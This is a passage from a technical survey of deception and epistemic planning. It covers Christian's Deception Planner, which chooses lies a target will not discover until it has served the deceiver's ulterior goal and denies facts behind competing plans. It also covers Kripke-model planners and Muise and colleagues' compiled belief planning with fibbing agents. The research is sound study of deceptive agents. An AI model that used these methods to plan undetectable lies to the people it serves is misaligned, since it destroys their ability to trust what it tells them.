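To find the candidate plan, Christian modified a planner called LPG, which improves an unfinished plan by small changes. LPG begins with an empty plan and the target's goals, and works backwards. An open precondition is an atom that an action needs but that nothing earlier in the plan supplies. The goals also count as open preconditions. In each round, LPG picks an open precondition and lists the changes that would deal with it. It can insert an action that adds the atom, and there may be several points in the plan where that action could go, or it can remove the action that needs the atom. LPG then estimates how much it would take to complete each resulting plan and keeps the best one. Occasionally it keeps a random one instead, which helps it get out of dead ends.

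The search depends on a good estimate of how many more actions a plan needs. Planners of the early 1990s such as UCPOP counted open preconditions, as though each would take one action. This ignores how hard each precondition is to achieve from the current state. Christian points out that getting to the top of the Eiffel Tower is much easier for someone who is already in Paris. In 1996 Drew McDermott developed a more accurate estimate. The planner solves a relaxed version of the remaining problem, in which actions have no delete effects, and counts the actions in that solution. LPG uses its own form of this estimate.

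Suppose Bob is in the hall and wants to bring back a letter from the study. He has to go to the study, take the letter and walk back, which is three actions. In the relaxed problem, going to the study does not delete in(Bob,hall), so he is in both places and needs only two actions. This estimate is too low, but the planner can compute it quickly because, without delete effects, an atom stays true once an action has added it. Christian says a relaxed plan always underestimates the remaining work, but that is guaranteed only for a shortest relaxed plan, and LPG builds its relaxed plans by a fast method that may miss the shortest.

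The Deception Planner adds two terms to LPG's estimate. Without the weights that Christian attaches to the terms, the total is

cost = 1 + conflicts + open preconditions + ulterior goals + discoverable lies.

A conflict occurs when one action deletes an atom that a later action needs. The first three terms come from LPG and guide the planner towards a plan that achieves the target's goals. The last two bias it towards plans that also suit the deceiver.

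The ulterior-goal term measures how far the unfinished plan is from an action that achieves the ulterior goal. That action must also contribute to the target's own goals, because otherwise the target would have no reason to perform it. Christian compares three ways of reaching a goal. One is a single action that does nothing for the ulterior goal, so its score is infinite and the planner discards it. Another is a chain of five actions, the third of which achieves the ulterior goal. It scores 5 for its length plus 3 for the third through fifth actions, for a total of 8. The last is a chain of ten actions whose final action achieves the ulterior goal, so it scores 10 + 1 = 11. The planner therefore starts on the chain of five.

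The same arithmetic can favour a plan that is too long. If the first action of the shorter chain achieved the ulterior goal, and the other chain had eight actions instead of ten, the scores would be 10 and 9, and the planner would start on the eight-action chain. Christian accepts such mistakes because a plan that misses the ulterior goals is useless to the deceiver. But a competing plan can also beat a longer candidate more easily.

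When there are several ulterior goals, they must all be true at once. A target that visits ug-room, leaves, and then picks up the key has achieved both goals, but not at the same time. The program therefore divides the unfinished plan at every point where an action makes an ulterior goal false, calculates the cost for each stretch, and uses the lowest.

The term for discoverable lies depends on the observation rules. For each fact, the program collects the rules that would reveal it and negates their triggers. The resulting condition must hold at every moment until the ulterior goals are achieved, but there may be many ways to satisfy it. If a rule needs three atoms to be true, it fails to fire in 2³ − 1 = 7 of the 8 cases, so a fact that two such rules could reveal stays hidden in 7 × 7 = 49 combinations. The plan may use different combinations at different times. For example, to keep someone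 from looking into a box, a plan could first keep the person out of the room and later have the box closed.

The term estimates how many more actions the plan needs to keep the lie hidden for long enough. In one of Christian's examples, the target discovers a lie if two atoms, O1 and O2, are both true. O1 is true at the start. The plan's second action adds O2 and its third achieves the ulterior goal, so the target would discover the lie one step too early, and the estimate rises to 1. The planner works backwards, so it next inserts the first action, which deletes O1 and returns the estimate to 0. The fourth action depends on the lie and will fail, but by then the third has achieved the ulterior goal.

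### Leading the target into the wrong room

In the five-room example, the planner begins with the target's goal of being in the goal-room. The last move could come from the start-room, room-a, room-b or ug-room. LPG's estimate is 12.50 for a move from ug-room and 12.38 for a move from any of the others. The ulterior-goal term adds 1 for ug-room, because a single further action puts the target there, and 2 for each of the others. The planner chooses the move from ug-room because its total is lower, at 13.50 compared with 14.38. Without the ulterior-goal term, it would have chosen one of the other moves. The log printed in the thesis gives different totals for this step, 7.50 and 9.62, but they lead to the same choice.

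The target now needs a way into ug-room. The planner picks the move from room-a because room-a really does connect to ug-room. A move from room-b would require lying about a connection, and the target would discover the lie and stop before reaching ug-room. The planner then adds the move from the start-room to room-a.

One of the remaining open preconditions is connected(ug-room,goal-room). It is false, and no action can make it true, so the planner adds it as a lie. The target would notice the lie in either room, so the lie is safe as long as the target is in neither.

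Finally, the target must get the key. The planner considers eight ways to insert a take action and chooses to have the target take the key while passing through room-a. This action adds has(target,key) and deletes at(key,room-a). One listing in the thesis deletes the target's location instead, which would leave the target with no location, but the program's input file has the correct version.

| Step of the candidate plan | Real situation afterwards | What the target can check |
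|---|---|---|
| Move to room-a | In room-a without the key | The key is there, as the deceiver said |
| Take the key | In room-a with the key | Nothing new |
| Move to ug-room | In ug-room with the key: ulterior goal achieved | There is no way on to the goal-room |
| Move to the goal-room | Does not happen | |

The deceiver only wanted the target to enter ug-room with the key, so the lie succeeds even though the target discovers it on entering. This depends on the target picking up the key before it reaches ug-room. If the key were in ug-room, the same lie would fail, because the target would see on arrival that it could go no further and stop before picking up the key.

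### Ruling out the target's alternatives

The deceiver still has to make sure the target chooses this plan. The target could instead reach the goal-room with the key by going through room-b. That alternative also takes four actions, but it relies only on true beliefs and would work.

The program finds such competing plans by running an ordinary planner on the target's own goals, starting from what the target will believe after hearing the statements chosen so far. If the planner finds a plan that is no longer than the candidate and misses the ulterior goals, the program looks for a belief that the plan depends on and denies it. The target must not discover that the denial is false until the ulterior goals are achieved. In the example, the deceiver cannot deny that room-a leads to room-b, because the target will see that it does while picking up the key. The target will not enter room-b or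 the goal-room before the ulterior goal is achieved, so the deceiver can safely deny that room-b leads to the goal-room. The program adds this lie and searches again.

The final log lists six statements, but the target already knows or believes three of them. The deceiver needs to make only the other three:

- The key is in room-a (true).
- Ug-room leads to the goal-room (false).
- Room-b does not lead to the goal-room (false).

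Another of Christian's examples shows why the choice of lie matters. The candidate plan has two actions, A1 and A2, and A2 achieves the ulterior goal. One competing plan is a single action that depends on the fact CINIT, so the deceiver denies CINIT. The other competing plan has two actions, which depend on BINIT1 and BINIT2. The deceiver has to deny BINIT1, because performing A1 lets the target observe BINIT2 and the target would discover a lie about it before reaching A2. The list of statements at the end of the example names BINIT2, which must be a misprint.

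Sometimes a competing plan depends only on facts that the target knows or will observe too soon. The program then tries to repair the candidate plan by removing some of its actions and filling the gaps differently. A target that knows more usually has more competing plans and fewer beliefs that the deceiver can overwrite, and a target that knows everything relevant cannot be misled. The deceiver also has a reason to say only what the candidate plan requires, since the target might use any extra information to find a competing plan.

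The planner does not always need lies. Suppose that ug-room led to the goal-room, that the target did not know this, and that the route through room-b were one room longer. The deceiver could then truthfully tell the target about the shortcut and the key, and the target would carry the key through ug-room and reach its own goal. The target would have no false belief about the building, so this would not be deception in the usual philosophical sense, although the target would still not know why the deceiver was helping. The search only mildly favours such honest solutions, because each lie is one step in the log and so affects the estimate much as an extra action would.

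### What the planner takes for granted

The Deception Planner's target is unusually easy to deceive. The deceiver knows its goals, its beliefs, its possible actions and everything it will notice. Some other process has already worked out which lies the target will accept, and put every other fact in K. The target believes the statements without asking why the deceiver made them. Christian notes that lie detection, a possible extension, would require the target to have a model of the deceiver. In later planners, the listener has reasons to doubt what it is told.

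The target also draws no conclusions from what it hears. In the five-room example, every connection works in both directions, but the program stores each direction as a separate fact. The deceiver denies that room-b leads to the goal-room but leaves in place the target's belief that the goal-room leads to room-b. A person would probably notice the conflict and might suspect a lie. The deceiver could also deny the second direction, which is equally safe to lie about, but the program does not require this. Christian proposes adding deduction rules so that a target could infer one direction from the other.

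The program may also miss a competing plan, because it stops searching after a set amount of time, whereas the target always finds a shortest plan. In the five-room example, the last search for a competing plan ended at its time limit, and the program then reported success. That result is correct, because after hearing both lies the target believes that the only way into the goal-room is from ug-room, and its shortest plan is the candidate. This would be hard to confirm by hand in a building with hundreds of rooms.

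Christian describes deception planning as NP-hard. In general it is at least as hard as ordinary planning, which Bylander showed to be PSPACE-complete, because it includes ordinary planning as a special case. In that case, the deceiver's ulterior goals are the same as the target's goals and the target sees through every lie at once, so the deceiver can succeed only if an honest plan exists.

The thesis contains no experiments. Christian explains that there was no group of real target agents to deceive, that standard planning problems would need so many additions that the choice of additions could decide the result, and that deceiving a formal target may have little to do with deceiving a person. He proposes testing the planner on randomly generated problems, comparing its lies with those people invent for the same situation, and asking people whether its lies would work. He concludes that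 the program succeeds "in a significant number of cases", but gives no count. The best evidence is the log of the five-room example, where the program found the candidate plan in 0.02 seconds. This shows that the parts of the algorithm work together on a small problem, but is little evidence of how often it would succeed on larger ones.

Christian also suggests letting the deceiver act before it speaks. In his example, a deceiver poisons a cup and gives it to the target to take to a king. The target could then carry out the deceiver's purpose without hearing a lie.

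Benke, Papasimeon and Miller (2021), who wanted a model of deception for military simulations, argue in *Modelling Strategic Deceptive Planning in Adversarial Multi-Agent Systems* that this approach does not suit a target whose goals directly oppose the deceiver's. They describe its objective as a plan that achieves both sides' goals. That description is a little too generous to the deceiver, since the plan only has to look that way to the target, and Danielle never gets her car towed. But an enemy commander is unlikely to accept planning advice from the other side, so the objection holds for most military uses.

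Their alternative builds deception into the observe–orient–decide–act loop, a model of decision-making that John Boyd developed for fighter pilots. The deceiver first gathers information about the situation and the opponent. It then imagines that the opponent is cooperative and works out what the opponent could do to help the deceiver reach its goal. Next it identifies the beliefs that would lead the opponent to act this way, and looks for ways to create them, such as jamming a radar or exploiting the opponent's biases. It makes a plan, carries it out and starts again as new information arrives. If an honest plan would work with less effort, the deceiver should find it through the same process.

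Benke and colleagues, like Christian, start from what the target should do and work back to what it should believe. They allow many ways of creating that belief besides making a statement. However, they present a position paper without a program, and they do not explain how a planner would discover the opponent's weaknesses for itself.

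## Beliefs about beliefs as sets of possible worlds

Ann's plan works only if Bob suspects nothing. If he hears footsteps and thinks she may have moved the letter, he may look in the kitchen first. If he asks her where it is, he will accept "in the study" only if he thinks she believes it. Ann's planner therefore has to track Bob's beliefs about both Ann and the letter. Belief atoms can represent such beliefs about beliefs only up to a nesting depth that the designer chooses in advance. Dynamic epistemic logic, which logicians developed in the late 1990s, has no such limit. It stores the situations that each agent considers possible and works out the agent's beliefs from those.

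### Worlds and arrows

*A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, 2017) starts with a father who has to collect his daughter's birthday present from one of two post offices, but does not know which. A single state can place the present at only one post office, so the planner stores two states, one for each, and the father believes whatever is true in both. He believes that the present is at one of the two post offices, but not that it is at either one in particular. Neither a single state for his beliefs nor belief atoms could represent this.

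A set of states is not enough for two agents, because Ann may also be unsure which situations Bob considers possible. Logicians handle this with a graph called a Kripke model, which has three parts:

- a set of worlds, each with a list of the atoms that are true there
- an accessibility relation for each agent, which is a set of arrows between worlds
- one world marked as the actual one.

An arrow for agent i from world w to world v means that if w were the actual world, i would consider v possible. The agent believes p if p is true in all the worlds it considers possible. In symbols, with Bᵢ for "agent i believes that",

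w ⊨ Bᵢ p if and only if v ⊨ p for every world v with w →ᵢ v.

The statement p can itself be about beliefs, so the same rule covers beliefs nested to any depth. Ann believes that Bob believes q if q is true in every world reached by following one of Ann's arrows from the actual world and then one of Bob's.

An action has its own graph, called an event model, whose nodes are the events that might be taking place. Like a STRIPS action, each event e has preconditions Pre(e), add effects Add(e) and delete effects Del(e), but its preconditions may also mention beliefs. Each agent's arrows lead from an event to the events the agent considers possible when that event happens. One event is marked as the actual one, and the action is applicable if the actual world satisfies that event's preconditions.

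The planner computes the result of an action with an operation called the product update, written ⊗. It pairs each world with every event that could happen there:

- The new worlds are the pairs (w, e) in which w satisfies Pre(e).
- The atoms true in (w, e) are (w \ Del(e)) ∪ Add(e), as in STRIPS.
- Agent i has an arrow from (w, e) to (v, f) if it has one from w to v and one from e to f.
- The new actual world is the old actual world paired with the actual event.

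The arrow rule means that an agent considers a new situation possible if it considered both the old situation and the event possible.

### The letter example with two worlds

At the start there is one world, in which Ann, Bob and the letter are all in the study. Both agents have an arrow from this world to itself, so everything they believe is true. They both notice when Ann sends Bob out, so the event model for send-out has only one event. The update again gives one world, w, which is the same as the first except that Bob is in the hall.

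Carrying the letter needs two events, because Bob does not notice it:

| Event | Requires | Effect | Ann's arrow | Bob's arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carry (actual) | in(Ann,study), at(letter,study) | Ann and the letter move to the kitchen | to carry | to nothing |
| nothing | No requirement | No change | to nothing | to nothing |

The world w satisfies the preconditions of both events, so the update produces two worlds:

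| World | True atoms | Ann's arrow | Bob's arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ = (w, carry), actual | in(Ann,kitchen), in(Bob,hall), at(letter,kitchen) | to v₁ | to v₂ |
| v₂ = (w, nothing) | in(Ann,study), in(Bob,hall), at(letter,study) | to v₂ | to v₂ |

Bob's only arrow from the actual world leads to v₂, so he believes that the letter is in the study. Ann's arrow leads back to v₁, so she believes that the letter is in the kitchen. Following her arrow and then Bob's leads to v₂, so she also believes that Bob thinks it is in the study.

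We can find out whether Bob suspects Ann by following his arrow and then hers. Both steps end at v₂, so he believes that she believes the letter is in the study. All further arrows stay at v₂, so he also believes that she believes that he believes this, and so on. These two worlds determine what Ann and Bob believe at every depth of nesting.

Changing where Bob's arrows from carry lead gives three versions of the story:

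| Bob's arrows from carry | Situation | What he believes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| to nothing | He is in the hall and suspects nothing | The letter is in the study (false) |
| to carry | He is in the study, watching | The letter is in the kitchen (true) |
| to both events | He is in the hall and knows that Ann might move the letter | The letter is in one of the two rooms, but he doesn't know which |

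If Bob watches, no arrow leads from the actual world to the one in which nothing happened, so the planner can delete that world.

In *Seeing is Believing*, Bolander attaches conditions to the arrows so that the designer doesn't have to pick the right version by hand, which would again build the deception into the description. Bob's arrow from carry leads to carry if in(Bob,study) is true and to nothing if it is false. The same event model then covers both orders of send-out and carry, and the planner can find that only one of them leaves Bob with a false belief. In the birthday example, a similar rule lets the planner determine that if the daughter is at home, the father must wrap the present at the post office.

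### Why false belief needs a weaker logic

Many models of knowledge use a logic called S5. In S5 each agent's arrows form an equivalence relation, so every world has an arrow to itself. The agent then always considers the actual world possible, so anything it believes must be true there. This suits knowledge but rules out false belief. In the letter example, if Bob had an arrow from v₁ to itself, he would no longer believe the letter is in the study.

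Bolander and Andersen (2011), in *Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems*, accept this limit. They model the Sally–Anne test, which psychologists use to check whether children understand false belief. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child passes by answering "in the basket" when asked where Sally thinks the marble is. In the S5 version, everyone knows that Anne might move the marble, so Sally ends up unsure where it is, like Bob when he knows that Ann might move the letter.

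Models of belief often use KD45, which drops the requirement that each world have an arrow to itself. It keeps three weaker conditions: an agent's beliefs are consistent, the agent believes that it has the beliefs it has, and it believes that it lacks those it lacks. Bob meets all three in the two-world model. Consistency requires him to have at least one arrow from every world.

An update can break this last condition. Bolander warns that a truthful announcement can leave a mistaken listener with inconsistent beliefs. Suppose Ann tells Bob that the letter is in the kitchen. The usual event model for an announcement keeps only the worlds where the announcement is true, so it keeps v₁ but removes v₂, along with Bob's only arrow from v₁. By the truth condition, Bob then believes every statement, because he has no accessible world left where it is false. A planner could therefore reach any goal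 of the form "Bob believes p" by telling him a truth that contradicts his beliefs. To rule out such plans, the model needs a rule for how people revise mistaken beliefs. Planners designed for lying to doubtful listeners include one.

Bolander also identifies two assumptions about Ann that would each make her beliefs contradictory if she attributed a false belief to Bob. The first is that she believes whatever she thinks he believes, and the second is that she thinks he believes whatever she believes. The first assumption would be correct for knowledge, since anyone who knows that Bob knows something can conclude that it is true.

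### Why the search may never end

Bolander and Andersen define an epistemic planning problem much like a classical one. It consists of an initial Kripke model s₀, a finite set of actions described by event models, and a goal formula that may mention beliefs at any depth. As before, a plan is a sequence of applicable actions a₁, …, aₙ that reaches the goal:

s₀ ⊗ a₁ ⊗ … ⊗ aₙ ⊨ goal.

The letter problem fits this definition, with the same goal and plan as with belief atoms.

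Classical planning is decidable, meaning that a program can always determine whether a plan exists, because there are only finitely many states to check. Bolander and Andersen prove that epistemic planning is also decidable for a single agent in S5. If the agent considers two worlds possible and the same atoms are true in both, the worlds are interchangeable. The program can merge them, which leaves only finitely many different models. With several agents, two worlds where the same atoms are true may still differ in what the agents believe there. The program then has to keep both, and the number of worlds has no upper limit.

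Bolander, Charrier and colleagues (2020), in *DEL-based Epistemic Planning*, show this growth with two generals who must attack together but can communicate only by a messenger whom the enemy may capture. General A has decided to attack at dawn, but general B does not know this, so there are two worlds, one in which A has decided to attack and one in which A has not. Sending the messenger has two possible events, delivery and capture. Delivery requires that A has decided to attack, whereas capture is possible in both worlds, so the update produces three worlds. If the messenger arrives, B knows of the decision, but A does not know that B knows. If B sends the messenger back to confirm and he arrives, A learns that B knows, but B does not know whether the confirmation arrived, and there are now four worlds. Each further message adds another world and another level of knowledge. However many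 messages arrive, the plan never becomes common knowledge, which would require that both generals know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

Bolander and Andersen use this kind of growth to prove that multi-agent epistemic planning is undecidable, meaning no program can determine for every problem whether a plan exists. They build a planning problem that imitates a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that works on an unlimited tape. Each world stands for one cell of the tape. The arrows of two agents alternate along the row of worlds, which gives each cell a left and a right neighbour. Every action performs one step of the machine and adds a world when the machine needs more tape. The goal is reached when the machine halts, so a plan exists exactly if the machine halts, and no program can decide that for every machine.

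The proof needs two agents if the goal can mention common knowledge and three if it cannot. According to Bolander, later work showed that two agents are enough without common knowledge, even if actions change only beliefs, not physical facts. Bolander and colleagues also describe an undecidable case with only two agents, three actions and six atoms, in which the actions and the goal are fixed and only the initial model varies.

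A search that tries shorter plans before longer ones will find a plan if one exists, given enough time and memory. If none exists, it may run forever. Bolander and Andersen think this is sometimes acceptable, because an agent would usually stop its planner after a reasonable time anyway.

### Restrictions that make planning decidable

Bolander and colleagues classify epistemic planning problems by what their actions may require and do. The goal can include nested beliefs in every class below.

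| Restriction | Is there a plan? | Does it allow the letter plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions and effects depend only on physical facts | Decidable | Yes |
| Preconditions are physical, and actions change only beliefs | PSPACE-complete | No, because the letter cannot move |
| No two events of an action are possible in the same world | PSPACE-complete | No, because Bob cannot acquire a false belief |
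| The plan has a maximum length | PSPACE-complete | Yes |
| Preconditions may mention beliefs of depth one, and effects are physical | Undecidable | Yes |
| Preconditions may mention beliefs of depth two, and actions change only beliefs | Undecidable | No, because the letter cannot move |

The rule that no two events of an action are possible in the same world prevents models from growing, which makes planning PSPACE-complete, as hard as ordinary STRIPS planning in the worst case. But the rule is too restrictive for deception. In the letter example, carry and nothing are both possible in w, so one world becomes two. If the model could not grow, it would still have a single world after Ann moved the letter. Bob's only arrow would lead from this world to itself, so all his beliefs would be true.

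The letter plan satisfies the condition that preconditions and effects depend only on physical facts, because carrying the letter requires only that Ann and the letter be in the study. Models in this class can still grow without limit, as in the two generals example, but they grow in a regular way. Bolander and colleagues use this regularity to build a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a sequence of actions and accepts exactly those that are plans. The running time may still be enormous. Bolander's upper bound is doubly exponential for a goal of depth one, such as Ann's, and adds another exponential for each further level.

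Allowing announcements that require a particular belief makes this class undecidable again, even if everyone hears them and the belief has only depth one. Persuasion easily introduces such requirements. For example, Cohen and Perrault's convince action requires the hearer to believe that the speaker believes p, a precondition of depth two. A planner that combines persuasion with private actions such as carry therefore has no general guarantee that its search will end unless it limits plan length. In 2020, Bolander and colleagues left open the case in which preconditions may mention beliefs of depth one and actions change only beliefs.

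*A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning* restricts the logic instead of the actions. It adds a rule called commutativity to S5. Under this rule, if Ann knows that Bob knows something, Bob also knows that Ann knows it. The resulting logic is little help in planning a deception, because S5 already excludes false beliefs.

### Planners that search through Kripke models

EFP, a family of planners by Francesco Fabiano, Tran Cao Son, Enrico Pontelli and others, performs this search directly. Its input language, mA\*, uses short, English-like statements instead of event models. For example, a user might write that carry causes at(letter,kitchen) and that Bob observes carry if he is in the study. The planner builds the event model from these statements. An agent that neither observes an action nor is aware of it believes that nothing happened. The language also has announcements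 and sensing actions, by which an agent finds out whether something is true. A later version of EFP also handles false announcements.

To limit the growth of the models, EFP merges worlds in which the same atoms are true and the agents have the same beliefs, and it skips models it has already visited. Its basic search is breadth-first: it checks all plans of one action, then all plans of two, and so on. This finds a shortest plan but soon becomes impractical, because with ten actions to choose from there are 10²⁵ sequences of 25 steps.

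Classical planners use estimates of the distance to the goal to guide their search, but these estimates are hard to adapt to Kripke models. H-EFP, a version of EFP, adapts some of them. Briglia, Fabiano and Mariani (2025), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics*, instead train a graph neural network to estimate the distance. This type of network takes a graph as input and repeatedly updates a list of numbers for each node using those of its neighbours. A Kripke model is already a graph, with worlds as nodes and arrows as edges labelled by agent. Extra nodes describe the goal, so the network can estimate distances to different goals.

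To produce training data, the planner explores small problems to a limited depth, skipping some branches at random. It then works backwards from each goal it found and records how many steps each model along the way is from the nearest goal. Each model is a separate training example, so a single run can supply tens of thousands of examples. During planning, the search continues from the model with the lowest sum of the steps taken so far and the network's estimate of the steps remaining. The planner solved 75 of 79 problems this way, compared with 49 when it used the network's estimate alone.

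Briglia and colleagues compared this search with breadth-first search on 66 problems that were not in the network's training data, allowing up to ten minutes per problem. For each kind of problem, they used a network trained on that kind. The last three rows below are averages over the middle half of the results, for problems that both methods solved.

| | Learned estimate | Breadth-first search |
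|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 59 | 61 |
| Models expanded | 64 | 242 |
| Time | 1.00 s | 0.92 s |
| Actions in the plan | 7 | 6 |

The network clearly guides the search, which expands only about a quarter as many models. But the planner solves slightly fewer problems and saves no time, because each estimate is slow to compute. Briglia and colleagues attribute the slowness to evaluating models one at a time and expect batch processing to help. A single network trained on two kinds of problem and tested more widely gave similar results. Both methods solved 55 of 59 problems, and the network reduced the number of models expanded from 389 to 288 but took about three times as long. In a separate comparison, this network solved 64 of 75 problems, while the best of H-EFP's hand-designed estimates solved 62. The evidence so far shows that the network improves the search's guidance, but not that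 it lets the planner solve much larger problems.

The plans described so far are fixed sequences, which can include unnecessary actions when the planner expects to learn something on the way. In Bolander's example, the father who does not know where the present is can always visit both post offices, which takes six actions. With a branching plan, he can go home after four actions in total if he finds the present at the first post office. The choice at each branch can depend only on what he knows by then. A deceiver can also use a branching plan. If Ann is unsure whether Bob can see into the study from the hall, she can check first and send him elsewhere only if he can see in.

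MEPK, a planner by Hai Wan, Biqing Fang, Yongmei Liu and others, returns branching plans. It describes the agents' beliefs with logical formulas instead of storing worlds and arrows. These formulas can contain disjunctions, so Bob can believe that the letter is in the study or the kitchen without knowing which. MEPK also has rules for revising beliefs, including nested ones, when new information contradicts them.

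Such planners are hard to compare because each has had its own input language. *E-PDDL* (2021) proposes a common language modelled on PDDL. It covers both EFP and RP-MEP, a planner that translates epistemic problems into classical ones. RP-MEP's own language, PDKB-PDDL, requires the designer to list every effect of each action, which *E-PDDL* describes as too restrictive for a general standard. In 2022, Alessandro Burigana and Fabiano proposed another language, EPDDL, to cover event models in general. Neither had clearly replaced the older languages by 2025, when Briglia and colleagues still called mA\* the most widely accepted comprehensive language for multi-agent epistemic planning.

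## Translating nested beliefs into classical planning

A designer who writes belief atoms by hand can easily forget an effect, and nested beliefs add many more to remember. Kripke models avoid that problem, but a planner that searches through them cannot directly use the fast search methods developed for STRIPS problems. Muise, Belle and colleagues (2015), in *Planning Over Multi-Agent Epistemic States*, restricted the beliefs agents can have so that each could be represented as an ordinary atom, and wrote a compiler that generates most of the belief effects. An existing planner can then solve the compiled problem. Muise, Belle and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Multi-agent Epistemic Planning*, extended the method and tested it on more problems.

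### Beliefs without "or"

The compiler accepts only restricted belief literals, which have the form

φ ::= p | Bᵢ φ | ¬φ.

A literal is a fact, a statement that an agent believes another literal, or the negation of a literal. "Bob does not believe that Ann believes the letter is in the study" qualifies, but "Bob believes that the letter is in the study or the kitchen" does not. Beliefs joined by "and" need no special form, because the compiler can list them separately.

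Leaving out "or" makes inference easy. Suppose Bob could believe that if Ann is in the kitchen, the letter is there too. This is equivalent to believing that either Ann is not in the kitchen or the letter is. If Bob then learned that Ann was in the kitchen, he would also come to believe that the letter was there, and the compiler would have to account for every combination of beliefs that produces a new one. In a consistent set of restricted literals, two literals never jointly imply a third that neither implies alone. The compiler can therefore compute each literal's consequences separately, before planning starts.

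The state records what the planning agent believes, and each negated literal has its own atom. Ann's state can contain at(letter,study) or ¬at(letter,study), or neither if she doesn't know where the letter is.

The designer also sets a maximum depth d, which keeps the number of literals finite. A literal of depth k starts with k belief operators. Each operator names one of n agents and says either that the agent believes what follows or that the agent considers it possible, so there are (2n)ᵏ combinations. After the operators comes one of p facts or its negation. The total is

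2p(1 + 2n + (2n)² + … + (2n)ᵈ).

With two facts, two agents and depth two, this gives 4 × (1 + 4 + 16) = 84 literals. Of these, 32 name the same agent twice in a row, as in "Bob believes that Bob believes p", and are equivalent to shorter ones. The published counts include such duplicates. For example, one problem in the 2015 paper has four agents, four secrets and two rooms. That makes twelve facts, one for each secret and one for each pairing of agent and room. At depth two the formula gives 24 × (1 + 8 + 64) = 1,752 literals, the number Muise and colleagues report.

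The compiled problem is also decidable because its set of atoms is finite. Epistemic planning in general is undecidable, and *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (2026) gives another proof of this.

### The effects that the compiler adds

To see how the compiler treats carry, we can reduce the letter example to two facts, at(letter,study) and in(Bob,study), and take the letter to be in the kitchen whenever it is not in the study. The designer writes that carry requires at(letter,study) and adds ¬at(letter,study), and that Bob notices it if he is in the study. The compiler has five rules for generating the remaining effects:

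- Consistency: an effect that adds a literal also deletes its negation.
- Closure: an effect that adds a literal also adds whatever the literal implies. For instance, if Bob believes p, he does not believe ¬p.
- Removal: an effect that deletes a literal also deletes every literal that implies it. If Ann can no longer assume that Bob considers p possible, she cannot assume that he believes p either.
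- Uncertainty: if the planning agent cannot rule out that an effect's condition holds, it gives up any literal that the effect would make false.
- Witnessing: an agent that notices an action believes its effects, provided that it also believes their conditions hold.

The compiler applies the rules to each other's results. For carry, the main effects on Ann's view of the letter and of Bob's belief about it are as follows:

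| Rule | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None (the designer writes this) | None | Add ¬at(letter,study) |
| Consistency | None | Delete at(letter,study) |
| Witnessing | Bob-believes in(Bob,study) | Add Bob-believes ¬at(letter,study) |
| Closure | Bob-believes in(Bob,study) | Add ¬Bob-believes at(letter,study) |
| Consistency | Bob-believes in(Bob,study) | Delete Bob-believes at(letter,study) |
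| Uncertainty | The state does not contain ¬Bob-believes in(Bob,study) | Delete Bob-believes at(letter,study) |

If Ann carries the letter away while Bob is in the study, he stops believing that it is there, and the designer does not have to remember to write that deletion. If Ann sends Bob out first, he notices that he has left, so her state contains ¬Bob-believes in(Bob,study). None of the conditional effects then occurs when she carries the letter, and Bob keeps his now false belief that it is in the study. The planner therefore finds send-out followed by carry, although the designer wrote nothing about what Bob believes after carry.

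Ann may also not know whether Bob is in the study. Her state then contains neither Bob-believes in(Bob,study) nor its negation. Only the uncertainty effect applies, deleting Bob's belief about the letter from her state, so carry no longer achieves the goal. She has to send Bob out first or find out where he is. This caution covers only doubts that can be represented in the model, so it does not help if the designer is wrong about what Bob can see from the hall.

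The same rules let Bob recover from a false belief. If the designer writes that Bob comes to believe whatever is true in the study when he returns to it, the compiler deletes his old belief about the letter. New information replaces a belief that contradicts it, whereas the usual announcement in a Kripke model can leave a mistaken listener believing every statement.

Muise and colleagues also show how to predict what another agent will plan. The program collects the literals in Ann's state that begin with "Bob believes" and removes those words, leaving the state as she thinks Bob sees it. It reduces the actions in the same way, to the effects she thinks he would reason with. An ordinary planner can then search for Bob's plan from that state, and would find that he goes to the study to get the letter. Repeating the operation shows, for example, whether Bob believes that Ann believes a plan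 exists. This gives the deceiver a separate state for the target, like the one in Christian's model, that no one has to maintain.

### Misconceptions in Grapevine

Muise and colleagues designed a test problem called Grapevine, in which agents spread secrets. At first each agent believes only its own secret. Agents move between rooms. Everyone sees every move, but only those in a room hear what someone says there. Goals can require misconceptions as well as the spread of secrets. For example, a goal can require agent a to believe b's secret while b believes that a does not.

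The version that Muise and colleagues tested in 2021 has three rooms in a row and lets agents lie. An agent can use *share* to state a secret it believes, or *fib* to state the negation of one. Listeners accept a statement only if they consider it possible, so they never change their minds. This condition also stops liars from believing their own lies, since a liar already believes the secret and so doesn't accept its negation. Cohen and Perrault's *convince* action did not prevent liars from doing so.

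One of the problems has four agents, a, b, c and d, who all start in the first room. In the goal state, c believes a's secret, but b believes that c thinks it is false. Four actions are enough:

1. Agent b goes to the next room.
2. Agent a shares its secret with c and d.
3. Agent b comes back.
4. Agent a says that the secret is false.

The lie has no effect on c, who has already accepted the truth. But b was out of the room when a shared the secret, so b thinks that c has no reason to doubt the lie and that c now believes it.

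In this plan, b makes the deception possible by leaving and coming back. The planner can choose b's moves because it controls every agent's actions, an assumption that Muise and colleagues acknowledge. A real deceiver rarely has such control over the target. If the designer removes b's moves from the problem, the goal can still be reached in five actions: a and c go to the next room, a shares the secret there, and c returns and tells b that the secret is false. But if b might move on its own, neither plan is guaranteed to work.

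### Problem sizes and running times

The 2021 version reduces the number of atoms by letting the designer mark a fact as always known, meaning that every agent always knows whether it is true and knows that the others do too. Such facts need no belief literals. In Grapevine, they include where the agents are and which rooms connect. With four agents and depth two, the compiled problem has 628 atoms, 584 of which concern the four secrets. Without any always-known facts, it would have 3,796.

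Muise and colleagues also tested a problem called Corridor, in which agents in neighbouring rooms overhear each other and the speaker may lie. The Grapevine rows below are for problems with eight goals.

| Problem | Agents | Depth | Atoms | Time to compile | Time to solve | Plan length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 3 | 1 | 54 | 0.10 s | 0.03 s | 8 |
| Corridor | 3 | 3 | 558 | 0.78 s | 0.04 s | 8 |
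| Corridor | 7 | 3 | 5,950 | 15.65 s | 0.68 s | 8 |
| Corridor | 3 | 5 | 18,702 | 55.69 s | 3.33 s | 8 |
| Corridor | 5 | 5 | 222,262 | 1,776 s | Out of memory | – |
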